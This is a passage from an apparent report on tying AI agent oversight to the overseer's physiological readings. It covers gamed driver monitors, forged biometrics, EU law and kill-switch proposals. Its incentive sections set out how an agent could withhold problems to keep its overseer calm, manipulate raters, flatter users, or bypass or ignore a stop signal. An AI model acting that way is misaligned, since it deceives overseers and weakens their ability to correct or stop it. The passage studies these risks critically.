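The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Of these, 98 percent stayed at the silent first stage, which lasted about three seconds on average. Drivers ended two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee.

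| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage warnings per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers apparently learned how long they could ignore the road before the consequences became unpleasant. In the seconds around first-stage warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Drivers also spent more of that time looking away from the road and doing other things. Once a warning ended, they took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner than they had in the first week. An engineer who saw only the escalated warnings and lockouts would think that drivers had become more attentive.

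The sample was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the warnings and did not measure the effect on crashes. IIHS acknowledges in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that the effect on safety is hard to measure, since several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one.

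The sensor also produced many false alarms. In about half of the first-stage warnings where the video was clear enough to tell, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough. The warnings distracted drivers because they appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time just before a first-stage warning and 56 percent of the time during it.

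A companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), followed 29 drivers for four weeks each in a Volvo with a similar system, Pilot Assist. The researchers split the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the trial. They measured the share of time drivers spent eating, grooming, handling a phone or doing something else that needed their eyes and hands.

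| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (before the updates) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (between the updates) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (after the updates) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

Drivers in group B kept at least one hand on the wheel for at least 99.9 percent of their time with Pilot Assist, even as their distraction tripled, so a perfect hand detector would not have registered the increase.

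However, group B's figure for weeks 3 and 4 comes from only about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist. Group A's increase was not statistically significant. Its drivers are also probably the ten Volvo drivers from the section on fitness, so they are not an independent sample. Group C was the most distracted even though its cars had the strongest reminders. But its drivers also used the highway more and had training that emphasised the system's benefits, so the study cannot show whether the reminders helped.

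David Harkey, the president of IIHS, attributes the results to the way people learn. If drivers learn from a car that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will nudge the wheel. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the British economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Small wheel movements are much weaker evidence of attention when drivers make them to silence a warning than when they make them to steer.

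Newer designs add a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. Under IIHS's *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1*, a system should ensure that the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel or ready to grab it. In early 2024, only one of the first 14 systems IIHS rated was acceptable and two were marginal, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). Quartz reported that none met all the requirements for monitoring the driver.

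A camera makes cheating harder, because a driver can nudge the wheel while reading a message but has to stop reading to look at the road. But it can't detect a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Some people are also trying to defeat the cameras. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of owners sleeping or playing video games at the wheel, though the clips don't show how common this is.

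### Forged body signals

An outsider can get past the check even when the treasurer is frightened if he can supply a calm reading from somewhere else. In 2017 the security researcher Simon Eberz and colleagues showed that imitated heart traces could fool a commercial wristband that recognised its wearer by ECG. LICET also uses an ECG to identify the treasurer, partly because common drugs do not change the shape of the trace enough to matter. That stability also helps a forger, because the treasurer can't replace a copied heart trace as she could a stolen password.

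Video is no more reliable as evidence of a living person. Some deepfake detectors looked for the slight changes in skin colour that each heartbeat causes, on the assumption that a fake face would lack them. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that deepfake videos can contain a realistic heartbeat carried over from the genuine footage used to make them.

LICET's defence against forged readings is attestation, for which Pereira defines four trust levels:

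| Level | What vouches for the reading | Pereira's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because software simulates the reading | Development only |
| L1 | The operating system vouches for the app | A consumer wearable connected to Apple's or Google's health software |
| L2 | A key built into the device signs the evidence | A Pixel Watch 2 with a security chip |
| L3 | A protected part of the processor attests to the sensor's measurement directly | Not yet available to consumers |

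Pereira's draft forbids anyone relying on the result from treating L0 or L1 readings as proof of a genuine measurement. The rule is sensible, but it undermines much of what the draft claims for LICET. The device Pereira names for the heart trace, an Apple Watch connected to Apple's health software, fits the description of L1, so under this rule a pass from the watch doesn't prove that it measured anybody's heart. Yet the draft's comparison with passwords and passkeys gives LICET an unqualified "yes" for liveness.

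A higher level would still not stop someone from presenting a false heart trace to a real watch, because the watch would sign the reading without detecting that it was false. It also matters who decides which level is good enough. The server has to state the level in its response, but Pereira lists the AI agent among the parties that may rely on that response. If the agent decides, LICET depends on the system it is supposed to restrain to enforce the restraint. The treasurer's bank should decide instead.

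The baseline is another weak point because it depends on the treasurer's own word that she was calm. Pereira requires protection against later changes to the stored baseline, but this does not help if the original recordings were misleading. In the earlier example, her pulse of 84 scored 2.8 and failed. If her baseline recordings had varied twice as much, perhaps because she was not resting, the same pulse would have scored 1.4 and passed.

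### What LICET's proof shows

After each authorisation, the server publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone knows a secret without revealing it. In the July version, a valid proof does not show that a valid biometric signature existed for the payment, although Pereira writes that it convinces an auditor of this. This objection does not come from a published review, but it can be checked with a few lines of algebra.

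The server derives a secret number w from the biometric signature and the code h that identifies the payment. It then multiplies a fixed point G on an elliptic curve by w to get a public key:

PK = w · G

Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from PK to w. The server also picks a random number r and calculates

R = r · G

c = SHA-256(R ‖ PK ‖ h)

s = r − c · w

(All these numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, which does not affect the argument.) The auditor receives R, c, s and PK. She recalculates c and checks that s · G + c · PK equals R. Substituting the definitions of s and PK gives

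s · G + c · PK = (r − c · w) · G + c · w · G = r · G = R

The secret w cancels out, so the check succeeds whatever w is. Somebody could choose w at random, without a watch, a patient treasurer or access to the server, and still produce a proof that passes. The proof shows that its maker knew the secret behind PK. But PK is new for each payment and comes inside the proof, so the auditor has no independent record to compare it with.

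The auditor could detect an outsider's forgery by checking whether the proof appears in the server's ledger. But she would then be relying on the ledger rather than the proof, and a dishonest operator could add false entries. It would be better for the server or the watch to register a long-term public key in advance and sign each result with the matching private key. The auditor would then know which server or watch had produced the result, but still not whether a living person had supplied the reading.

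### Why an AI might influence the reading

An AI system may be able to change a person's reading without forging anything, because it communicates with the person. Suppose the charity's agent spends an afternoon merging donor records, and may run only while the treasurer's stress reading stays in range. Its developers trained it to finish such jobs, and finishing is worth 100 points. If it reports problems as it finds them, there is an 80 percent chance that her reading stays in range until the end. If it keeps the problems to itself, the chance rises to 95 percent, but it loses 5 points because she can't help to solve them. The expected scores are:

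report problems: 0.80 × 100 = 80

withhold problems: 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90

Training on this score would favour withholding the problems. In general, influencing the reading raises the expected score if the increase in the chance of finishing, multiplied by the value of finishing, exceeds the penalty. Here the increase is worth 15 points and the penalty is 5, and neither figure accounts for the treasurer's health.

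The agent could also keep the treasurer calm by working so carefully that there are few problems to report. That would be good for everybody, but the score would be the same if she were calm only because she didn't know the work was going badly. The agent could learn to hide problems without wanting to keep running, because training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. An agent that plans ahead might find the same strategy after reading the rule in its instructions.

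Goodhart's law may apply even more strongly to an AI system in training than it did to the Tesla drivers. The drivers received an average of 276 warnings each over a month, whereas a developer can train an AI system on far more simulated sessions. Training can therefore exploit a much weaker connection between what the system does and how the person's reading changes.

The most relevant evidence comes from systems trained on people's ratings rather than their physiological signals. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models to win human approval, then asked people to judge the models' answers within a few minutes. The training made the models better at convincing these judges but not at the tasks. The same year, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, a small minority of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those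 users while behaving well with the rest. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the updated model flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on users' ratings may have contributed to the flattery.

These cases are good evidence that training can reward a system for influencing the people who rate it. The evidence is weaker for body signals, which are noisier than a thumbs-up and harder for a system to control through conversation.

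### When a helpful AI would bypass the check

Even an AI that aimed only to benefit the treasurer could have a reason to get around a body signal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to benefit a person but is unsure what would benefit her. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to stop it.

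Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of doing its overseer 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing her 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she stops the action exactly when it would be harmful, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Waiting is the best choice, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

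This result depends on her decision carrying information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a chance event unrelated to that value replaces her decision, waiting is never better for the robot than the better of acting and switching off. A body signal can resemble such a chance event. If LICET refused 28 percent of actions, good or bad (the rate for calm, honest sessions calculated in the section on consent), waiting would be worth only 0.72 × 2 = 1.44. The robot would serve her better by bypassing the check and acting at once.

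If the signal stops 28 percent of good actions, it must stop more than 42 percent of harmful ones for waiting to be worthwhile. It probably wouldn't reach that rate for mistakes the treasurer doesn't notice, like the duplicate payment to the builder. An ordinary stop button gives a helpful AI a better reason to cooperate, because the treasurer presses it in response to something she has noticed about the action.

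A sensor that measures the overseer's fitness for duty could weaken the stop button. In the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is confident about what she wants and expects her to decide badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of uncertainty and human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reworks it as a game in which one player's actions reveal information to the other. If the AI learns from a sensor that its overseer is exhausted, this reasoning gives it grounds to ignore her when she tries to stop it. It would be safer to send the reading to a separate program that can only restrict the AI, and to make the stop button work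 whatever the reading is.

The off-switch game is a simple model in which the robot makes one decision and the person is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather information and then decide for itself. Developers generally don't build today's AI agents around an explicit estimate of how uncertain the agent is about a person's wishes. The model is therefore better evidence about what to aim for than about how existing agents behave.

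### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Interruptions can also distort what an AI learns, even if it never tampers with the signal. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

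A stress reading could have the same effect on the charity's agent. If the treasurer worries when the agent searches old accounts for fraud, and her worry stops the agent, the agent may learn to avoid that work, even if it is valuable.

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is for the agent to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning, a common method, has this property under certain conditions, such as enough opportunity to explore. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will next take the best action it knows, even if an interruption forces it to take a different one. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so interruptions affect its estimates unless the designer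 modifies the method. According to the World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all learning algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible.

Safe interruptibility works when the interruption temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action. If the bank instead rejects a payment because of the treasurer's pulse, the learning algorithm may treat the rejection like any other failed payment and adjust the agent's behaviour to avoid it. Safe interruptibility also does not help if the reading is part of the reward, as in McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car, because the agent then gains by changing the reading even if nobody interrupts it.

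### When the incentive disappears

In the donor records example, the agent scored 90 points instead of 80 by withholding problems. Any of four changes would remove this gain.

| Change | Report | Withhold | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot affect the reading | 80 | 75 | Almost anything it tells her could affect her mood |
| A stopped job earns as much as a finished one | 100 | 95 | The agent may stop trying to finish, or try to get stopped |
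| The agent learns as if interruptions never happen | 100 | 95 | The training method may not allow it |
| Withholding problems carries an expected penalty of 15 points | 80 | 75 | Somebody has to detect it |

The first change is realistic for an agent that works overnight and sends the treasurer nothing, but then her stress reading reflects little of its work. For an agent that talks to her all day, a penalty may be more practical. A colleague could compare the problems in the agent's activity log with those it reported to the treasurer. If the colleague would catch the agent half the time, each detected case would need a 30-point penalty to give an expected penalty of 15. The agent must also be unable to edit the log.

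## What monitoring costs the person watched, and what the law allows

A charity that ties an AI agent to its treasurer's pulse has to monitor her for as long as she oversees the agent. The readings can reveal illness, medication and mood, and her employer may later use them against her. European law already bans some monitoring of this kind, depending on what the software infers, so the same smartwatch can be legal for one purpose but not another.

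### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the weak position of workers and students and doubts about the science. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

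*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, do not bind the courts but show how the Commission reads the ban. The Commission counts volunteers, contractors and job applicants as people at work, so an unpaid treasurer qualifies. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which in the Commission's view include heartbeats, brain activity and typing patterns. It therefore applies to software that detects anger from the way the treasurer types, but not from her words.

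The Commission reads the exception narrowly. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not protecting property from theft or fraud. General stress monitoring and software that looks for burnout do not qualify. An employer may measure anxiety only where it creates a specific danger, such as in work with hazardous chemicals, and may not reuse the data to judge performance. Member states can adopt stricter rules to protect workers.

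The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions, so monitoring them needs no exception. The helpline in the section on wellbeing could probably use its counsellor's sleep record to plan her shifts, but not her stress score.

### Drowsiness, fear and calm

Consider three employers who monitor the people overseeing their AI agents. One checks for drowsiness, one for fear under duress and one for calm.

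The drowsiness check is probably outside the ban, since the Commission gives a system that warns tired pilots and drivers as an example of what is allowed. But the Commission regards measuring employees' boredom as prohibited unless there is a specific danger. The brain signals in NASA's engagement index could change with either fatigue or boredom, so the legality of a reading might depend on which one it is used to measure. Recording where an overseer looks is legally safer, since the Commission allows eye tracking in online exams if the software does not infer emotions.

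The check for fear is probably illegal if it is meant to protect money. It might be legal if the agent changes drug doses, because a coerced approval could kill a patient. Even then, the Commission expects the employer to ask whether a less intrusive method would work, and a duress code is an obvious candidate.

The check for calm is harder to classify. LICET refuses a request because of a "state anomaly", without naming an emotion. That label may not take the check outside the ban, since the Commission warns against evading the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods.

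Pereira also claims that LICET verifies intent. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority think the ban covers both, while the Future of Privacy Forum says it seems to leave intentions out. If the Forum is right, the ban would not apply to LICET, but the Act would still classify it as a high-risk system. LICET, which Pereira presents as a basis for human oversight, would then need human oversight itself, and whoever used it would have to tell the people it monitored that it was in use.

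A company might reply that a fixed formula is not an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition, under which an AI system infers from its input how to generate its output. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The argument for exclusion is fairly strong for the volatility index in *From Interpretation to Restraint*, because its rules and thresholds are fixed. It is weaker for LICET, which calculates each person's baseline from their own data.

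Regulators have done little to settle such questions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Article 5 bans about a year after they took effect.

### What Article 14 asks of oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It does not require body sensors. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. A design that let the treasurer stop a high-risk system only while she was calm could therefore breach the article.

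The charity's bookkeeping agent is probably not high-risk. High-risk uses include some in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Article 14 was due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates.

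The article also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system and can depend on how it organises the work. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on the AI requires knowing what the right decision was.

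Signs of calm do not rule out automation bias, since people who trust a machine too much have little reason to feel alarmed. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. Its pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes after the automatic throttle malfunctioned, which Htin attributes to their trust in a reliable system. The pilots might well have passed a check for calm, though nobody measured their pulses.

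### The articles that the two proposals cite

Pereira cites Articles 9, 12 and 26(5) of the AI Act in support of LICET. Articles 9 and 12 deal with risk management and logging. Pereira reads Article 26(5) as requiring deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, to ensure "human oversight capability", but paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to give them the necessary support, none of which a pulse reading supplies. The draft does not cite Article 14.

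*From Interpretation to Restraint* claims to align with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and lists Articles 5(1)(d), 13, 15 and 52. Two of these do set such requirements: Article 13 on information for deployers, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 5(1)(d) bans predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, and Article 52 covers how the most powerful general-purpose models are classified. The reference to Article 52 probably follows the numbering of the Commission's 2021 proposal, in which that article contained the transparency rules for emotion recognition that are now in Article 50. The older numbering does not explain the reference to Article 5(1)(d), which in the proposal was about police use of live biometric identification.

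These errors do not make either design illegal, but they are a reason to give the claims of compliance little weight.

### Health data and consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies even where the emotion ban does not. It prohibits using health data, or using biometric data to identify someone, unless an exception applies. LICET does both, identifying the treasurer by her heart trace and assessing her mental fitness by her blood oxygen.

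The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because it includes data that cannot identify anyone. The Commission applies this broader definition to the Act's ban on emotion recognition, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, according to the Act's preamble, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. Under the GDPR's narrower definition, the ban might not cover a stress monitor that could not identify its wearer, although the monitor's readings could still be health data.

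Privacy law restricted emotion monitoring before the AI Act existed. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls. The authority emphasised the vulnerable position of employees but did not classify their voices as biometric data.

Explicit consent is one of the GDPR's exceptions, but an employee's consent is a weak legal basis because she may fear for her job if she refuses. A system meant to verify that she consents freely to payments might therefore depend on consent to monitoring that she did not give freely. Her consent would be more convincing if she could decline to wear the watch and approve payments another way. But a thief could then force her to use that alternative, so the check would lose most of its value against coercion. An employer who wants a compulsory check therefore usually needs a different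 legal basis, such as a specific law that requires it.

Pereira argues that LICET satisfies the GDPR's principle of data minimisation because its ledger contains no raw readings. However, each entry records the treasurer's supposed cognitive state and risk of coercion, and anyone who independently recalculates the chain of codes needs those entries. If the server detects possible drug use, it sends that reason to the agent, whose activity log other people may read. Erasing an entry could also be difficult because later codes depend on it.

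Some American states protect brain data specifically. In 2024 California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by its consumer privacy law, which also protects employees. The definition covers measurements of nervous system activity but not information inferred from non-neural data, so it would include the EEG recordings in the Baxter experiments but probably not pulse readings. The law lets people limit some uses of this data but does not ban collecting it. Colorado's 2024 law covers neural data only if someone uses or intends to use it for identification, and it excludes people acting as employees. It would therefore largely not apply to an employer who used an EEG cap only to detect errors.

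### People whose normal readings differ

Body sensors do not work equally well for everyone. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared hospital patients' blood tests with readings from pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, the true level was below 88 percent in 11.7 percent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 percent for white patients. LICET refuses anyone whose reading is below 90 percent, so if a watch had the same bias, the test would miss dangerously low oxygen more often in people with dark skin. The test could also wrongly refuse people with severe lung disease, because some live with levels around 90 percent and can still think clearly.

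A personal baseline helps when someone's readings are unusual but stable, such as a pulse that is always fast. It helps less with a condition that comes and goes, such as some forms of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). If an episode begins after the baseline sessions, the irregular beats can look like a state anomaly. If an episode occurs during a baseline session, it can widen the range that counts as normal and make fear harder to detect.

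New medication causes a similar problem. Suppose the treasurer starts taking a beta-blocker for migraine and her resting pulse falls from 72 to 58, a drop of 19 percent. LICET should then flag her baseline for manual confirmation, because the drop exceeds 15 percent. To explain the flag, she might have to tell her employer about the prescription.

An average can hide such differences, as in the EU's test for drowsiness warnings. Suppose a check wrongly refuses 5 percent of requests from 950 overseers and 40 percent from 50 others who have a medical condition. The average is about 7 percent, but at five requests a day, an overseer with the condition would face about two wrong refusals a day, compared with one every four days for her colleagues. EU law requires employers to make reasonable accommodation for disabled workers, which here might mean providing another way to approve requests.

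Monitoring can also worsen the state it measures. The European Commission notes that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work. If a nurse loses a shift's pay whenever the sensor detects fatigue, she has a reason to hide it. Her employer could reduce that incentive by paying her for the shift and keeping the reading out of her performance reviews.

### Does a calm heartbeat make someone answerable?

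The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

Htin applies the idea of a moral crumple zone to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Htin argues that people naturally lose attention when they monitor a mostly reliable machine, and that the driver took blame for a badly designed system. She is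 not a pure example, however, because she could have watched the road and braked.

Physiological records could be used to blame the person monitored. Suppose an AI system recommends a change to a patient's drip and gives the nurse 20 seconds to approve it, without explaining why. She approves, and the dose kills the patient. The monitoring system logged her cognitive state as normal and her risk of coercion as low, so the hospital's lawyers argue that she made a free and competent decision.

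The log does not justify that conclusion. Sterz and colleagues count epistemic access among the requirements for moral responsibility, and a calm heartbeat is not evidence that the nurse could have known the dose was wrong. The lawyers might reply that she should not have approved something she didn't understand, and she does bear some responsibility for that if she could have refused without penalty. But that is different from knowingly approving a fatal dose. The hospital bears more responsibility, because it gave her 20 seconds and no explanation. A fairer log would record what the screen displayed, how long she had and what would have happened if she had refused.

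Monitoring can also shift blame towards the employer. If the sensor found that the nurse was exhausted and the hospital left her on duty, its managers could hardly claim ignorance. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula from American negligence law, under which someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the loss L:

B < P × L

Suppose a relief nurse costs €300, and leaving the exhausted nurse on duty adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €1,000, so the hospital should call the relief nurse. The reading helps the exhausted nurse only if she can obtain it, which is a reason to give her a copy.

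### Why pilots and nuclear workers accept fitness checks

Defenders of body sensors can point out that many people already accept fitness checks at work. Pilots have medical examinations, and some drivers take breath tests. American nuclear plants test staff at random for drugs and alcohol. They also generally limit control-room operators to 16 hours of work in any 24-hour period and 72 hours in any seven-day period.

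Lives depend on these workers, which justifies more intrusion than the risk of paying a builder twice does. The tests also measure something closely tied to impairment. A doctor checks for a legitimate medical explanation before a nuclear plant acts on a positive drug test, and the worker can challenge the result. Limits on working hours require no body data.

A pilot who passes a breath test has shown only that he is sober, not that he chose the right runway or consented to the airline's decisions. LICET's ledger gives a pass a much broader meaning on weaker evidence. The draft also provides no medical review or appeal.

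The Germanwings crash showed that acceptance has limits even in aviation, because the co-pilot had concealed his illness. A fitness check for the nurse would be easier to defend if it began with limits on her hours and used a drowsiness alert only to call a relief nurse. She should also be able to report that she is tired before any sensor detects it, without losing pay.

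## Comparison with other ways of keeping people in control

Body sensors compete for money and attention with at least six alternatives: approval prompts, a second approver, a manual stop, limits on what the AI can reach or spend, software that monitors the AI and calls a person, and planted errors that test whether reviewers catch faults. For example, instead of fitting a nurse with a drowsiness sensor, a hospital could buy a pump that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum, whether the nurse is alert, exhausted or out of the room.

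### What a sensor on the overseer can learn about the AI

The main objection to body signals is that a sensor on the overseer can learn about the AI only through what she perceives. Let A stand for what the agent is doing, P for what the overseer perceives and B for the reading from her body. Unless the agent can affect her body directly, for example by turning up the office heating, the influence runs in a chain:

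A → P → B

For any such chain, a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

I(A; B) ≤ I(A; P)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reading therefore can't contain more information about the agent than her perceptions do. If her screen looks the same whether the agent is paying a builder or a thief, and she has no other source, both sides are zero. Better electrodes would make no difference.

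The same limit applies to the overseer's decisions, including a decision to press a stop button, but she can look for more information. A treasurer who is unsure about a payment can open last week's bank statement, while a sensor can't detect her reaction to it until she does. The objection therefore applies to using body signals to check the AI, but not to using them to detect whether the overseer is asleep.

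### Approval prompts

An approval prompt records a person's answer to an action that the AI proposes. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, for a long time asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent.

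A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. If 1 command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of all commands. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything.

Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This fits what *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

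The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and those who saw more than 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6 percent is so low that the true rate could be much higher and prompts would still not be a reliable safeguard.

Prompts take time and interrupt work, so people get rid of them. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

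A body sensor would probably not have helped the testers much, because most of them were presumably awake, and a decline within a single session looks more like habit than sleepiness.

### One minute per approval

Requiring a body reading for each approval would also slow the overseer down. LICET needs at least 60 seconds of measurement, so one person can approve at most 60 actions an hour. If the server refuses 28 percent of calm sessions, as calculated in the section on consent, only about 43 of those actions would be approved.

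The number of overseers needed is at least

(number of agents × actions per agent per hour) / 60

A single agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions an hour and would need six people to cover them. One reading could cover a plan of 50 steps, and people seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. But the agent's later actions may differ from the plan a person approved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for those actions.

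### A second approver

A second approver reviews the same action as the first, which takes another person's time. If each independently catches 80 percent of faults, together they catch 96 percent (1 − 0.2²). At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's test, two independent reviewers would catch only about 25 percent.

In practice, second reviewers are often not independent of the first. In 2021 Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published a study of nurses giving medicines in an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required a second nurse to check, only about 1 percent of the checks were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. They found no significant difference in errors between doses that received the required double check and those that did not. The charity would therefore do better to give its second approver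 different information, such as the bank statement.

A second person has a clearer advantage over a watch against coercion and bad intentions, because a robber has to control two people and an embezzler needs an accomplice. After the Germanwings crash, the EU's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, though it later let airlines decide whether to require this.

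### Stop buttons and the "kill switch" bills

A stop button does not monitor anything, so it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, which the guard at Waterfall did not do. A button for one program is easy to build, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that advanced AI systems run on many computers, so switching off one machine would not stop them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account by blocking the credentials that the agents need. MuleSoft says the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it, but an outside test would have to confirm this.

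American politicians proposed several laws of this kind in 2026. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. They would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use these powers, and companies that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day.

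The company, not the government, would carry out the order, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the law would therefore still rely on companies' cooperation. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough and fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

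Other proposals would also give officials power to stop an AI system:

- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a new federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- A California government report recommends that the state be able to order a shutdown that stays in force during any appeal. Al Bayan's *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies* (in Arabic) adds that independent bodies would regularly test whether models can resist being shut down. The report concedes that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

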